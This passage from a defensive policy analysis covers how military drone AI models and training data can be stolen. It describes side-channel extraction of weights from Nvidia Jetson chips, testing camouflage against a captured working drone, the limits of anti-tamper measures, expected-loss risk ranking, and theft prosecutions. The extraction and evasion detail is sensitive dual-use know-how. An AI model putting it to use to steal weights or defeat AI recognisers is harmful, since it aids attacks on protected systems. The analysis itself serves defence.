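| Drone with the readable module | Terrain pictures and code listing target types | It chose its own target at the end of the flight |
| Hornet | Airframe and electronics | Engineers fully understand the onboard computer and can read its protocols and data |

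None of these cases provides public proof that anyone recovered a complete set of weights from a captured drone. The lack of proof is weak evidence that nobody has, because an intelligence service that had the weights would gain more by keeping that secret and using them to test camouflage.

### Copying an aircraft and copying a file

An older case gives some idea of how long it takes to copy a complex aircraft. In December 2011, Iran obtained a largely intact RQ-170, an American stealth reconnaissance drone. It displayed what it called a copy in May 2014. In February 2018, Israel shot down an Iranian drone that its military described as modelled on the RQ-170. Iran therefore took roughly two to six years to get a copy into service, and outsiders could not tell whether the copy's sensors and stealth matched the original's.

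The imaginary drone is much simpler. Going by CSIS's estimate, an adversary could replicate its commercial hardware in weeks. Copying the model's weights file takes seconds once someone can read it. The captor could have the model within an afternoon or never get it, depending mostly on how well the programme has protected the file.

### Reading weights from a locked chip

If the file is encrypted, a captor can try to work out the weights while the chip is using them. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues did this in *BarraCUDA* (2023) on two Nvidia Jetson boards by measuring the electromagnetic radiation the chips gave off while calculating. They attacked a standard image-recognition network with millions of parameters, which are its weights and the constants it adds during its calculations.

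| | Jetson Nano (older) | Jetson Orin Nano (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Layers (steps of the calculation) reached | 2 | 1 |
| Time to take the measurements | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to prepare them | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The larger part they recovered was well under 1% of the network. It was probably also the least secret part, because the first layers of a vision model mostly respond to edges and colours. In the drone's recogniser, those layers may hardly differ from the public model it was built on. The researchers also filled the test network with random values, so the experiment can't show how useful a partly recovered recogniser would be.

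The attack requires a lot of access. Horvath and colleagues had to open the device and measure it while it ran, and they used a second, identical board to prepare. They also needed to know the model's design, though other researchers have found ways to recover that too. On the newer board, they had to choose the inputs as well. A captor could meet all these conditions, but only with a working drone and a laboratory.

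Computing time is the larger obstacle. If the drone's model fills 20 megabytes at two bytes per weight, it has 10 million weights. At six minutes per weight, recovering them all would take one machine about 114 years, or 1,000 machines about six weeks. Horvath and colleagues judged that they lacked the resources to extract a full model, but that a state or a wealthy company would have them.

The newer board is harder to attack. To recover a weight in the model's first layer, the attacker has to consider 256 possible values. In later layers, the chip combines four weights at a time, so the attacker has to consider about 4.3 billion combinations. The team suggested ways to reduce that number but did not test them on deeper layers. The difference between the boards matters for the drones in Ukraine because Russia's usual module belongs to the newer Orin family.

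The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) cites the attack as evidence that even commercial, closed-source software on such chips can leak a model's parameters. That is right in principle, but the attack's cost makes it a poor first choice for a captor. The researchers in the Zaporizhzhia case did not need to measure radiation because the module was unencrypted.

Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access to the device, which a programme can't do once it has lost a drone. Horvath and colleagues suggest shielding the chip, adding electrical noise, or shuffling the order of its multiplications. They warn that some of these defences slow the model down, which may be a problem for a drone chasing a moving vehicle.

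### Testing a drone that still works

An adversary that captures a drone may not need the model's weights to learn how to hide tanks from it. The adversary can put a tank under a net, point the drone's camera at the tank from different sides and distances, and note when the drone detects it.

If the captor tries 100 well-spread views and the drone misses the tank in 70 of them, the true miss rate is probably within about nine percentage points of 70%. With 1,000 views, the margin shrinks to about three points. Tests on a surrogate model would measure the surrogate's miss rate just as precisely, but no number of them would show how far the surrogate differs from the drone. Results from the captured drone apply to the rest of the fleet as long as the fleet uses the same model and camera.

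The views do have to differ, since a hundred frames from one approach are little better than a single test.

Testing the whole drone also shows how the camera and the model work together. If a printed pattern blurs with distance, as RAND's did on the Jeep, a captor with the real camera will find out before painting its vehicles. The captor could also measure the range at which the drone begins to recognise a target. If the drone recognises a bare tank at 800 metres and a netted one at 300, the net gives the crew another 500 metres, or about 33 seconds to shoot or move if the drone flies at 15 metres a second.

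The captor also needs to see the drone's output. Because the imaginary drone marks vehicles on the operator's screen, this requires a ground station or a way to read the chip's output directly. The connection instructions that the programme sends to airframe makers would help. A V2U without a modem shows its decisions only by where it flies, so a simulated flight like the one Kuzyakin described would be especially useful.

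A captor can also learn things unrelated to recognition, such as how a weapon flies. In February 2026, EurAsian Times reported that Kuzyakin's centre had examined a jet-powered Ukrainian attack drone that speeds up as it approaches air defences or jammers. If the report is correct, gunners who know about the acceleration can aim further ahead of the drone.

A captured drone can also mislead its captor. A crash may shift the lens or damage the infrared sensor, so a net that hides a tank from the captured drone may not hide it from an undamaged one. The drone may also be running a model that has since been replaced. The captor would be wise to confirm the results on a second drone and to watch whether drones at the front keep missing the netted tanks.

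### Anti-tamper and a stored model

The US Department of Defense (DoD) describes four approaches to anti-tamper. The programme can deter, impede, detect or respond to an attempt to reverse-engineer the drone. DoD developed these approaches for weapons in general, but they also apply well to a weights file.

Deterring means discouraging the captor from trying. For a model, the best deterrent is probably to leave little on the aircraft that is worth the effort. A drone used in the desert doesn't need a model that also recognises ships, and no drone needs the test pictures, old versions of the weights or notes in the code about the model's errors.

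Impeding means slowing the captor down, and for a model the usual method is encryption. The programme scrambles the weights file so that nobody can use it without a key, a short secret number. If the key is in the same storage as the file, the captor can read both. To prevent this, the programme can store the key in a part of the processor that uses the key without revealing it.

Encryption does not stop a captor from running the model on a working drone. The chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, so the drone unlocks its own model each time it starts. A captor who only wants to test camouflage can switch the drone on without having to break the encryption.

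To prevent this, the ground station could send the key just before launch, and the drone could hold it in memory that is erased when the power fails. A wreck with a dead battery would then contain only the scrambled file. But a brief power cut in flight would also erase the key. If jamming had already cut the radio link, the drone couldn't receive it again and would finish the flight without a recogniser.

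A light sensor, or a fine wire that breaks when the lid moves, can detect someone opening the case or probing the chip, but only while it has power, and a wrecked weapon may have none.

A weapon system usually responds to tampering by erasing data. Wiping a 32-byte key is much quicker than overwriting the 20 megabytes of weights it encrypts, and it makes them just as unreadable if the adversary can't get another copy of the key. Explosives are a cruder response. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* reports that Ukrainian soldiers obtained a Russian drone with its machine-vision computer intact because the operator had forgotten to arm the fuse on the charge that should have destroyed it when it fell. Protection that depends on a soldier remembering a step under fire will sometimes fail, and across a large fleet it may fail often enough to give an adversary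 an intact system.

Giving each drone its own encryption key offers limited protection. A captor who extracts one key can open only that drone's file, but the file contains the same model weights that every other drone carries.

### Weaker versions for export

Countries often remove a weapon's best features before selling it abroad, because they can't control how the buyer guards it. The drone programme could sell a version whose model recognises fewer vehicle types or works at shorter range. If an adversary captured one from a buyer, it would get a less useful model.

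But a weaker export model trained on the same frames may still be a good surrogate for the original, so a net that fooled the export model would have a fair chance of fooling the original too. Judging by RAND's results, training the export model on separate data would help only partly.

Civilian products can expose a military model in the same way. A Russian soldier who operates the Lancet attack drone mentioned an AI feature called "Ira" that guides the final approach. Bondar connects this with IRRA, software that the Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, advertises for civilian drones that inspect energy sites and look for fires. She concludes that they probably share a software architecture. If she is right, someone who bought a civilian ZALA drone through an intermediary could learn something about the Lancet without capturing one.

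### What protection costs

Anti-tamper measures that suit an expensive missile can be too expensive for a cheap drone. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each, while estimates for the Hornet range from $5,000 to $12,000. If protection added $200 to each aircraft, it would raise the Molniya's price by two-thirds and the Hornet's by 2% to 4%. An army with $5 million could then buy 10,000 protected Molniyas or more than 16,000 unprotected ones.

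Shielding and casing also add weight, which leaves less for the battery or the payload. A coating that stops a captor from removing a chip makes repair harder, because a technician near the front can't replace the chip either. If the programme gives repair shops a way to unlock the drones, it has to guard that access as well.

The largest drawback of tamper protection may be that it makes the weapon less reliable. Suppose a hard landing triggers the tamper sensor once in 1,000 flights and wipes the key. If 3,000 drones fly 50 times each, about 150 of them will lose their recogniser to false alarms. Soldiers who have seen this happen may start to disable the sensor.

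GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) is an early public account of how American programmes decided what to protect. In 1999, DoD asked the military services to protect technologies that were both critical and vulnerable. In 2004, GAO found that programmes ran into higher costs and delays, especially when the protective technique was immature or the weapon was already in design or production. For the 2008 follow-up, GAO interviewed officials from 14 programme offices.

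Of the five programmes GAO interviewed that had experience choosing protection, four had trouble working out how much was enough. A programme that chose too little might have to add more later, which raised costs and could make the weapon perform worse. One programme identified critical information in its system, while another service with a similar system identified none and planned no protection. An adversary that captured the second system could have learned the information the first programme was protecting.

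Programmes also struggled to find out what they were protecting against. Some received contradictory intelligence about how well foreign countries could reverse-engineer equipment. One waited six to nine months for a threat assessment. A drone team that retrains its model every week would replace that model about 30 times in the same period.

GAO recommended department-wide direction on anti-tamper. DoD disagreed, saying that a directive it was already updating would deal with the problem. In 2015 it issued a directive devoted to anti-tamper. That doesn't seem to have settled how much anti-tamper is enough, since contractors were still complaining in 2022 about measures they considered unnecessary.

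GAO's findings are old, and they describe how programmes made decisions about protection, not whether it worked or whether any programme had enough. There is little public evidence on how well such protection works, partly because a country that published its results would help the next adversary that captures one of its systems. In 2026, specialists still regarded a tamper-proof module for frontier model weights as something that had yet to be designed and built, so the drone programme can't assume it can buy a suitable one for a few hundred dollars.

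### How long the loss lasts across a fleet

When every aircraft carries the same model, the fleet's security depends on every captured aircraft wiping its keys. If one captured drone in a fleet of 3,000 fails to do so, the captor gets the weights used by all of them. The fleet remains exposed until the stolen model has been replaced on every aircraft in use, and in some respects longer.

An update can change the list of target types, the encryption keys and the flight behaviour as well as the weights. If enemy gunners have learned that the drone speeds up near air defences, engineers can vary how fast it goes or where it speeds up.

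An update can't improve the camera. If the captor has measured the distance at which a tank becomes a blur, that distance will stay about the same until the programme fits a new lens or sensor. A larger model might get more out of the same blurred picture, but it may not fit on the chip. Changing hardware takes longer than sending a file. Judging by the dates of the interceptions, Russia may have needed up to three months just to remove the modems from the V2U.

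The captor also keeps what it has learned about the old model. As with a stolen model file, many of the captor's camouflage nets still work against a model retrained on the same images, so the programme needs images of the camouflage now in use.

The programme could also install different models on different aircraft, so that a net tested against one model might fail against another. Suppose a net hides a tank from model A in 70% of views, and model B misses the tank in 85% of those views. If two drones with model A look from the same position, both will miss the tank about 70% of the time. If one of them carries model B instead, both will miss it about 60% of the time. This improvement is modest, and the programme would have to train, test and update two models. The gain would be larger if the models were trained on different data or used different sensors.

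If the drones download updates over a network, a captured one may keep downloading them, which would give the captor each new model at the same time as the fleet. Giving each drone its own key lets the programme cut off a missing aircraft without affecting the others. But someone has to report the loss promptly, and units in retreat may have other priorities.

Faster updates shorten the useful life of a captured model, and one Russian product is designed to provide them close to the front. Mushtra-E, made by the drone company Kronshtadt with a state research institute, automates the cycle of collecting new pictures, checking them, retraining the model and putting it back on the aircraft, according to Bondar. It comes in versions for airbases, headquarters and units in the field. It accepts pictures only from the user's own aircraft, so the user doesn't have to send sensitive images or models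 to another company. It is unclear how widely Russia uses it, and by August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

A unit with such equipment could respond to a new kind of net within days. But an enemy that overran its position could capture labelled frames, training software and several versions of the weights. These would give the enemy far more than any crashed drone could, including the means to produce the next model.

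## Ranking the assets and choosing protection

The drone programme is almost certain to lose aircraft to the enemy, though the harm would be small. A theft of its labelled frames is much less likely but could do more harm, and for far longer. The programme has to weigh both likelihood and harm when it decides where to spend its money.

### Consequence, exposure and threat

According to DAU, DoD rates the risk to each item of critical program information (CPI) by three factors. Consequence is the military advantage lost if an adversary compromises the item, and the time and resources needed to regain it. Exposure is the likelihood that an adversary will get the finished system through battlefield loss or export. Threat is the adversary's interest in the item and skill at obtaining it. Staff combine the three factors into a level of risk, which they record in the anti-tamper plan. DAU doesn't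 give a formula for combining them, and programmes have to request the detailed guidelines from DoD.

DAU advises programmes to assume the highest level of exposure, the one for exported systems, unless they can show otherwise. That suits a drone that regularly crashes in enemy territory. But DoD's definition of exposure doesn't work for the labelled frames, which never leave the laboratory on an aircraft. Their exposure in this sense is zero, so any formula that multiplied the three factors would give them zero risk, however much adversaries wanted them. To compare data with aircraft, the programme has to count every route by which an adversary could obtain an asset, including hacking and bribery.

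Multiplying exposure by threat gives the chance of compromise in a given year. If there is a 50% chance that a foreign intelligence service tries to steal the frames this year, and a 10% chance that it succeeds if it tries, the chance of theft is 5%. For the weights on the aircraft, exposure is close to certain, because a programme that loses 200 drones a month will almost surely lose an intact one within the year. The chance of compromise therefore depends mostly on whether the enemy's engineers can read the chip.

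### Why scores from 1 to 5 mislead

A common shortcut is to score likelihood and consequence each from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. The drone programme might use a scale like this one.

| Score | Chance of compromise in a year | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 10% | Under 2 months |
| 2 | 10% to 29% | 2 to 5 months |
| 3 | 30% to 49% | 6 to 11 months |
| 4 | 50% to 69% | 12 to 30 months |
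| 5 | 70% or more | Over 30 months |

The scores put losses in order but don't measure their size. A loss scored 4 for consequence can be ten times as long as one scored 2, yet the multiplication treats it as only twice as bad. Suppose one asset has a 9% chance of compromise each year, which would mean a loss of 29 months. It scores 1 × 4 = 4. Another has a 31% chance and a loss of two and a half months, so it scores 3 × 2 = 6 and ranks higher. The first asset should rank higher, because its average loss is 0.09 × 29, or about 2.6 months a year, compared with 0.31 × 2.5, or about 0.8 months, for the second.

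Each band also covers very different probabilities. A theft with a 1% chance and a theft with a 9% chance both score 1 for likelihood, so the programme could cut the chance of a theft from 9% to 1% without changing its score. Multiplying by a third score for threat would distort the result further if staff had already considered the adversary's skill when they scored likelihood, because that skill would be counted twice.

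Scores can help a team quickly sort fifty assets into those that need a closer look and those that don't, but they are a poor way to choose among the few with the highest scores.

### Counting months of lost advantage

The programme can instead estimate how many months of advantage it would lose from each compromise and multiply that by the chance of the compromise happening in a year. A partial loss counts in proportion, so losing half the advantage for six months counts as three months. The figures below are invented to show the method.

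| Compromise | Chance in a year | Months lost | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the labelled frames | 5% | 24 | 1.2 months |
| Capture of a drone and extraction of its model | 60% | 3 | 1.8 months |
| The same, with anti-tamper | 20% | 3 | 0.6 months |

The captured model ranks first until the programme adds anti-tamper protection. That protection cuts the expected loss from capture by two-thirds, so the data then rank first even though nothing about them has changed. A ranking is therefore valid only for a particular set of protections, and the programme has to redo it after each purchase.

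The 1–5 scale would not have shown this change. The frames score 1 × 4 = 4 and the model protected by anti-tamper scores 2 × 2 = 4, so they tie, although the expected loss from theft of the frames is twice that from theft of the model.

An average can also understate the importance of a rare disaster. A 5% chance of theft each year means about a 40% chance of at least one theft in ten years. A commander who could cope with losing three months but not two years might reasonably protect the data first, even if the captured model has the higher expected loss. The team should show the worst case next to the average and let whoever is responsible for the programme decide.

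Some harm can't be measured in months, such as the loss of life if stolen metadata lead the enemy to a camera crew. The programme should list such cases separately and set a minimum standard of protection for them, rather than invent a way to convert lives into months. Losses from different assets also overlap. A thief who already has the frames and the design can train a good surrogate model, so stealing the weights too would add less to what the enemy can do. Adding the two expected losses together would count some of the damage twice.

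### When the estimates are doubtful

The 5% chance of data theft is only an estimate, but the team can work out how wrong it would have to be to change the ranking. Without anti-tamper, the expected loss from capture is 1.8 months a year, and data theft would match it if its chance were 1.8 ÷ 24, or 7.5%. With anti-tamper, the losses are equal at 2.5%. So if the team is confident that the chance is above 7.5%, the data come first whether or not the drones have anti-tamper. If it is confident that the chance is below 2.5%, the captured model comes first. In between, the data come first only if the drones have anti-tamper.

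A table of low and high estimates, also invented, shows which uncertainties matter most. It keeps the months lost fixed at 24 and 3 and varies only the probability.

| Compromise | Chance in a year: low, best guess, high | Expected months lost |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the frames | 1%, 5%, 15% | 0.2, 1.2, 3.6 |
| Capture, without anti-tamper | 40%, 60%, 80% | 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 |
| Capture, with anti-tamper | 10%, 20%, 50% | 0.3, 0.6, 1.5 |

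The estimate for data theft varies fifteenfold, far more than the others, so the team would benefit most from studying that threat. It could hire testers to try to steal the frames. It should also test the anti-tamper protection, because if that cut the chance of extraction only to 45%, capture would still lose the programme 1.35 months and rank first.

The 24-month estimate is doubtful too. If the programme adds frames as fast as Ukraine does, a stolen copy might be out of date after eight months. The expected loss from data theft would then be 0.4 months, less than the expected loss from a captured model even with anti-tamper protection.

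Uncertainty is not a good reason to go back to scoring assets from 1 to 5. The scores depend on the same guesses and make it harder for a colleague to see which ones to challenge.

### Where threat estimates come from

The Defense Intelligence Agency gives DoD programmes an assessment of the threat to their CPI. DAU advises programmes to request a counterintelligence report, such as a Technology Targeting Risk Assessment, to confirm an adversary's interest and skill. A programme must have that assessment by Milestone A, an early decision point in DoD's process for buying equipment. Staff should update the threats in the counterintelligence support plan every year.

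These reports describe interest and skill in words such as "high", so the drone team would probably have to turn those words into a percentage itself. It should write down a range and the reasons for it. The frames are probably not CPI, so the team may also have to ask for a threat assessment that covers them.

Public statements by intelligence agencies mostly show that adversaries are interested. In December 2026, NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the models, research and people of AI laboratories (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). NSA said this while denying reports that it was slowing down AI, not in a formal assessment, and it gave no numbers. In their September advisory on distillation, NSA, CISA and FBI judged that six Chinese companies had copied American models "likely with Chinese government awareness".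 That judgement helps in assessing the threat to a commercial model, but it has little bearing on a small recogniser that the public can't query.

Hackers stole a drone vision kit in 2026, so somebody wants assets very like the imaginary programme's. Court cases show how thieves work and what they choose to steal.

#### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company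 and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer with a modified copy of Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the trade-secret counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September, the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding was appealing in October, when the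 State Department imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Ding took know-how in written form, which a programme focused only on its model files might guard poorly. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking a model's weights or its training data. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet it went on for about a year at one of the world's most capable technology companies. The drone programme therefore shouldn't rate theft as very unlikely on the assumption that only a skilled spy agency could manage it.

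#### Su Bin and American military aircraft

Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman, pleaded guilty in an American court in March 2016 to conspiring with two people in China to hack Boeing and other US defence contractors. Over several years, they stole data on the C-17 military transport aircraft and on American fighter jets. Su told the hackers which people, companies and technologies to target. Once inside a network, they sent him lists of its files, and he picked which ones to steal and translated some of the stolen files into Chinese. In July 2016, the court sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

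The hackers could get into the network but needed someone who understood aircraft to tell them what was valuable. With a well-labelled catalogue, they would have needed much less of that help. The drone programme's ranking would be even more useful to a thief, because it lists the assets in order of value and records how well each one is protected. It belongs among the programme's most closely guarded documents.

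#### What the cases leave out

Neither case gives a reliable estimate of how often theft happens, because both involve thieves whom investigators caught and American courts could try. The cases leave out thieves who escaped notice or stayed in a country that wouldn't extradite them.

A lack of known thefts is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose ten programmes like the drone's have each run for two years without a known theft. If the true chance of theft were 14% a year, this would still happen about one time in 20, and more often if some thefts went unnoticed. A team with no reported thefts should therefore keep a wide range, as in the table above.

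### RAND's five kinds of attacker

In its 2024 work on protecting model weights, RAND sorted attacks into five categories by the attacker's resources and skill, and described a matching security level for each. A system at level 3, for example, can probably stop attacks in the first three categories. The budgets below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Attacker | Typical operation | What the matching level demands |
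|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 | Basic precautions, such as updating software and limiting access |
| 2. Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Good industry practice throughout, such as encrypted storage and a second proof of identity at login |
| 3. Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Weights in a few monitored places, few people with access, interfaces that resist copying, and checks on staff |
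| 4. Leading state hacking groups on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Much stricter isolation, and hardware that protects the weights while the model runs |
| 5. The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Completely isolated networks, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and specially designed hardware |

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. It drew up a list of ways to steal model weights and asked the experts how feasible each would be for each kind of attacker. The published scores are rough averages. The experts sometimes disagreed strongly, and most commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND describes its attacker categories as thresholds on a continuous scale, so an attacker at the top of one category may differ little from one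 at the bottom of the next.

Frontier companies seem to have reached about level 3, though none of the estimates here comes from an inspection. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the theft of frontier models, puts them broadly at that level in 2026. In *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker guessed that most were finishing level 2 or moving into level 3, and that a few had begun some work on level 4. The speaker added that the companies don't publish this information. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice does not reach level 5.

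If they are right, a determined foreign state could probably steal a frontier model's weights, including those of models that DoD buys. A military office that relies on such a model can't secure the weights itself, but it can keep its own tuning examples and documents off the supplier's ordinary systems and plan for an adversary having the same model.

For the drone programme, the categories are more useful than the levels, because RAND designed the levels for weights that stay in a data centre. But level 3's requirements suit the labelled frames well, because the frames can stay in one place and few people need to copy them in bulk. The sites in the 2020 audit that didn't consistently enforce strong passwords or a second proof of identity would not have met even level 2.

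Reaching the right level for one asset doesn't protect the others. RAND has since extended the levels to algorithmic insights, which it considers harder to protect than weights. It thinks many frontier developers may already take the measures needed at the lower levels.

### The NSA guidance that Congress ordered

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), the US Congress told the director of NSA to write guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. The guidance would be especially helpful for ranking assets, because NSA must identify the parts of AI development and supply chains that, if an adversary got access to them, would contribute to its progress in advanced AI or give it a way to compromise AI systems. NSA must also identify vulnerabilities and describe how to prevent, detect and recover from attacks.

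The work falls to NSA's AI Security Center, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). NSA now calls it the *Super Intelligence Security Center*. Its remit covers the defence industry and the government's national security systems, and includes protecting training data and models from theft.

As of early December 2026, no such guidance on theft seems to be public. Section 6601 sets no deadline and lets NSA publish the guidance in classified form, so it may already exist. The drone programme should ask its security office or NSA whether it does.

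The NSA's public advice covers related problems. Its 2025 guidance on AI data concentrates on unreliable suppliers, poisoned data and data that gradually stop matching the real world, according to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*. A later document covers risks from each part of the AI supply chain, including training data, models, hardware and outside services, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*. Both can help the programme choose safeguards, but neither replaces an official judgement on which assets a hostile state would find most useful.

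### Matching protection to the ranking

The ranking shows where the programme stands to lose most. The programme should spend next on the protective measure that saves the most months for its price, which may protect a lower-ranked asset. These figures are also invented.

| Measure | Expected loss before and after | Months saved a year | Cost a year | Months saved per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
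| Anti-tamper on 2,400 new drones, at $200 each | 1.8 to 0.6 | 1.2 | $480,000 | 0.25 |
| Fewer copies of the labelled frames | 1.2 to 0.5 | 0.7 | $100,000 | 0.7 |
| A second, different model on half the fleet | 1.8 to 1.5 | 0.3 | $150,000 | 0.2 |

The captured model ranks first, but limiting copies of the data gives nearly three times as much protection per dollar as anti-tamper. A programme with $100,000 to spend should start with the data. With $600,000, it could afford anti-tamper as well. Adding the second model would then save only about 0.1 months a year, because there would be much less risk left for it to reduce.

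Swanson (2024), who was then in charge of data and software policy for the US Army's equipment buyers, wrote in *The Calculus of Caution* that "[e]ach mitigation adds expense and time". She compared overprotection to putting a bank vault's lock on a child's piggy bank, and advised programmes to use the fewest measures that bring the risk down to a reasonable level. The Army was then building a framework with three layers of protection. Every AI tool would get the first layer, and the most valuable tools would get all three. This is a sensible way to sort whole systems, but a programme still has to decide which assets inside a system need the strictest layer.

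The team can also count delay in months. If fitting anti-tamper delayed the drone's entry into service by two months, the 1.2 months a year that it saves would take 20 months to make up for the delay. According to Kraus, DoD's leaders currently want programmes to judge such trade-offs "as if we were at war", and this favours measures that don't hold up a release.

#### Limiting copies

Suppose the labelled frames are stored in ten places, including the labelling firm's computers and several laptops, and each has a 0.5% chance of a theft in a year. The chance that a thief gets the frames from at least one of them is about 4.9%. Keeping only four copies lowers that chance to about 2% and the expected loss from 1.2 months to about half a month.

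The programme could get down to four by having the labelling firm work on the programme's server instead of keeping its own copies. The firm would need a fast connection and would have to stop work whenever the server failed. Engineers would also lose the convenience of working on a laptop. If this delayed each monthly update of the model by a day, the drones would fly with an older model for 12 days a year. The older model would still work, so only part of the advantage would be lost on those days. If it were a quarter less effective, the loss would equal three days of advantage, or about 0.1 months.

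The programme shouldn't count its backups as waste. With only one copy, a fire could destroy years of collection.

#### Controlling access

Ding's job allowed him to use much of what he copied, so a password would not have stopped him. Limits on how much each person can copy might slow down a thief like him. If the drone programme has 100,000 frames and lets each engineer download 1,000 a day, one engineer would need 100 days to copy them all, which gives security staff time to notice. Anyone who needs more could ask a second person for approval.

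These checks take up working time. If each of ten engineers lost 15 minutes a day to logins and approvals, the programme would lose two and a half hours of work a day, about a third of one engineer's working day. It would also need someone to read the logs. Tighter limits can weaken security if engineers respond by keeping private copies, which the programme doesn't know about and can't protect.

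#### Separating the data

The programme could divide its frames among three separate stores. If each store had a 5% chance of theft and the thefts were independent, the chance of losing all three would be tiny. But the chance of losing at least one would rise to about 14%.

Whether this helps depends on how useful a third of the frames is to a thief. If the theft of a third means a loss of eight months, the expected loss is 3 × 0.05 × 8 = 1.2 months, the same as before. If a third is enough to train a good surrogate and the loss is 15 months, the expected loss rises to about 2.2 months. The second case is quite possible, because a random third of the frames covers most of the same vehicles and seasons as the whole.

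It makes more sense to separate information by what it reveals. The training program doesn't use the place or time at which a soldier filmed a tank, so the team can move those details to another system and replace them with a code. It can also store the test pictures and the records of known failures apart from the training frames. A thief who broke into one system would get either the pictures or the places, but not both. The separation also makes it harder for the team to combine them when it needs to, for example to find out why the model fails in one region. The team also has to check file names for place names and the video itself for printed coordinates.

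#### Keeping some data off shared systems

The most sensitive files can stay on a computer with no network connection. The test pictures and failure records are good candidates, since they are small and few people need them every day. The team would have to carry new models to that computer for testing and carry the scores back, which might add hours or a day to each release. The team would also have to install security updates by hand.

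Keeping the main collection off shared systems has much bigger drawbacks. Other DoD units could not train on the frames, so their models would be worse. Withholding them would also conflict with the department's January 2026 order to open up data, under which an official has seven days to justify a refusal to share. A written ranking, with its estimates and reasons, would make that deadline easier to meet. As a compromise, the team might let other units train models on its server without downloading the frames, as Ukraine does with its partners.

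#### Training varied models

Putting different models on different aircraft can reduce the damage from a theft, though it doesn't make theft less likely. In the table, it cuts the loss from a captured model from 3 months to 2.5. However, every update needs a second round of training and testing, and it takes more work to find out why one drone detected a tank and another didn't.

Using two different model designs gives little protection against data theft if both models learn from the same frames, because a thief could train surrogates of several designs on them. A team worried about data theft would do better to spend the money on new kinds of footage.

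### When to rank again

The team should revisit the ranking whenever it reassesses its CPI, and after any sale, capture or theft. DAU also tells programmes to check periodically whether their countermeasures still work.

| Event | What the team should change |
|---|---|
| A new type of data arrives, such as infrared video of a new launcher | The months that a theft of the frames would cost |
| A new model replaces the old one | The value of the old weights, once no aircraft carries them |
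| An ally buys the drone | The chance of capture or copying, including from the buyer's own bases |
| The enemy captures a working drone | The estimate for extraction, and the spending on faster updates |
| The programme or a similar one reports a theft | The chance of theft, or the value of guarding what the thief already has |

A routine retraining on similar frames needn't reopen the whole ranking, but a public model as good as the drone's own should.

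After a theft, the programme has to change its approach as well as its figures. If a thief has copied the frames, better security for the old collection will protect it only from other thieves, and the money would be better spent on new footage. Even without a theft of its own, the drone team might raise its estimate of the risk from 5% to about 10% if two of 20 similar programmes reported data thefts in one year. The expected loss would double to 2.4 months, and the data would rank first even without anti-tamper.

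### Proposals to make companies report thefts

A programme can only react to a theft it knows about. Defence contractors must already report a cyber incident within 72 hours if it affects controlled technical information. Two bills in the US Senate would add reporting duties for companies that supply AI to DoD.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on 2 June, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The bill would give companies that supply DoD with frontier models 72 hours to report a theft of model weights, credible evidence of an attempted theft, poisoned training data or an attempt by a foreign adversary to get sensitive information about a model. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour by a model.

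In each report, the company would have to state whether, as far as it knew, anyone had accessed or altered the weights, training data, source code or evaluation data. It could hardly do so without a good list of its assets. DoD would pass the reports to NSA's AI security centre, among others, and notify Congress within seven days.

In October, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed a second bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. It has the same 72-hour limit for stolen weights, but would also require companies to tell DoD who has access to the weights and to certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate. This would help DoD judge the threat before a theft, though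 it would also put a list of people worth recruiting or blackmailing in one more place.

Neither bill seems to have become law by early December 2026. Kraus points out that most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has passed as part of the annual defence act, so Congress could still adopt parts of either bill that way.

Even if both passed, they would probably not cover the drone's manufacturer, which makes a small recogniser and has no contract of that size. A crashed aircraft also would not count as a cyber incident under the existing rules. The programme would have to write its own terms. These would require suppliers to report any loss of frames or weights, and drone units to report each missing aircraft and the model version it carried.
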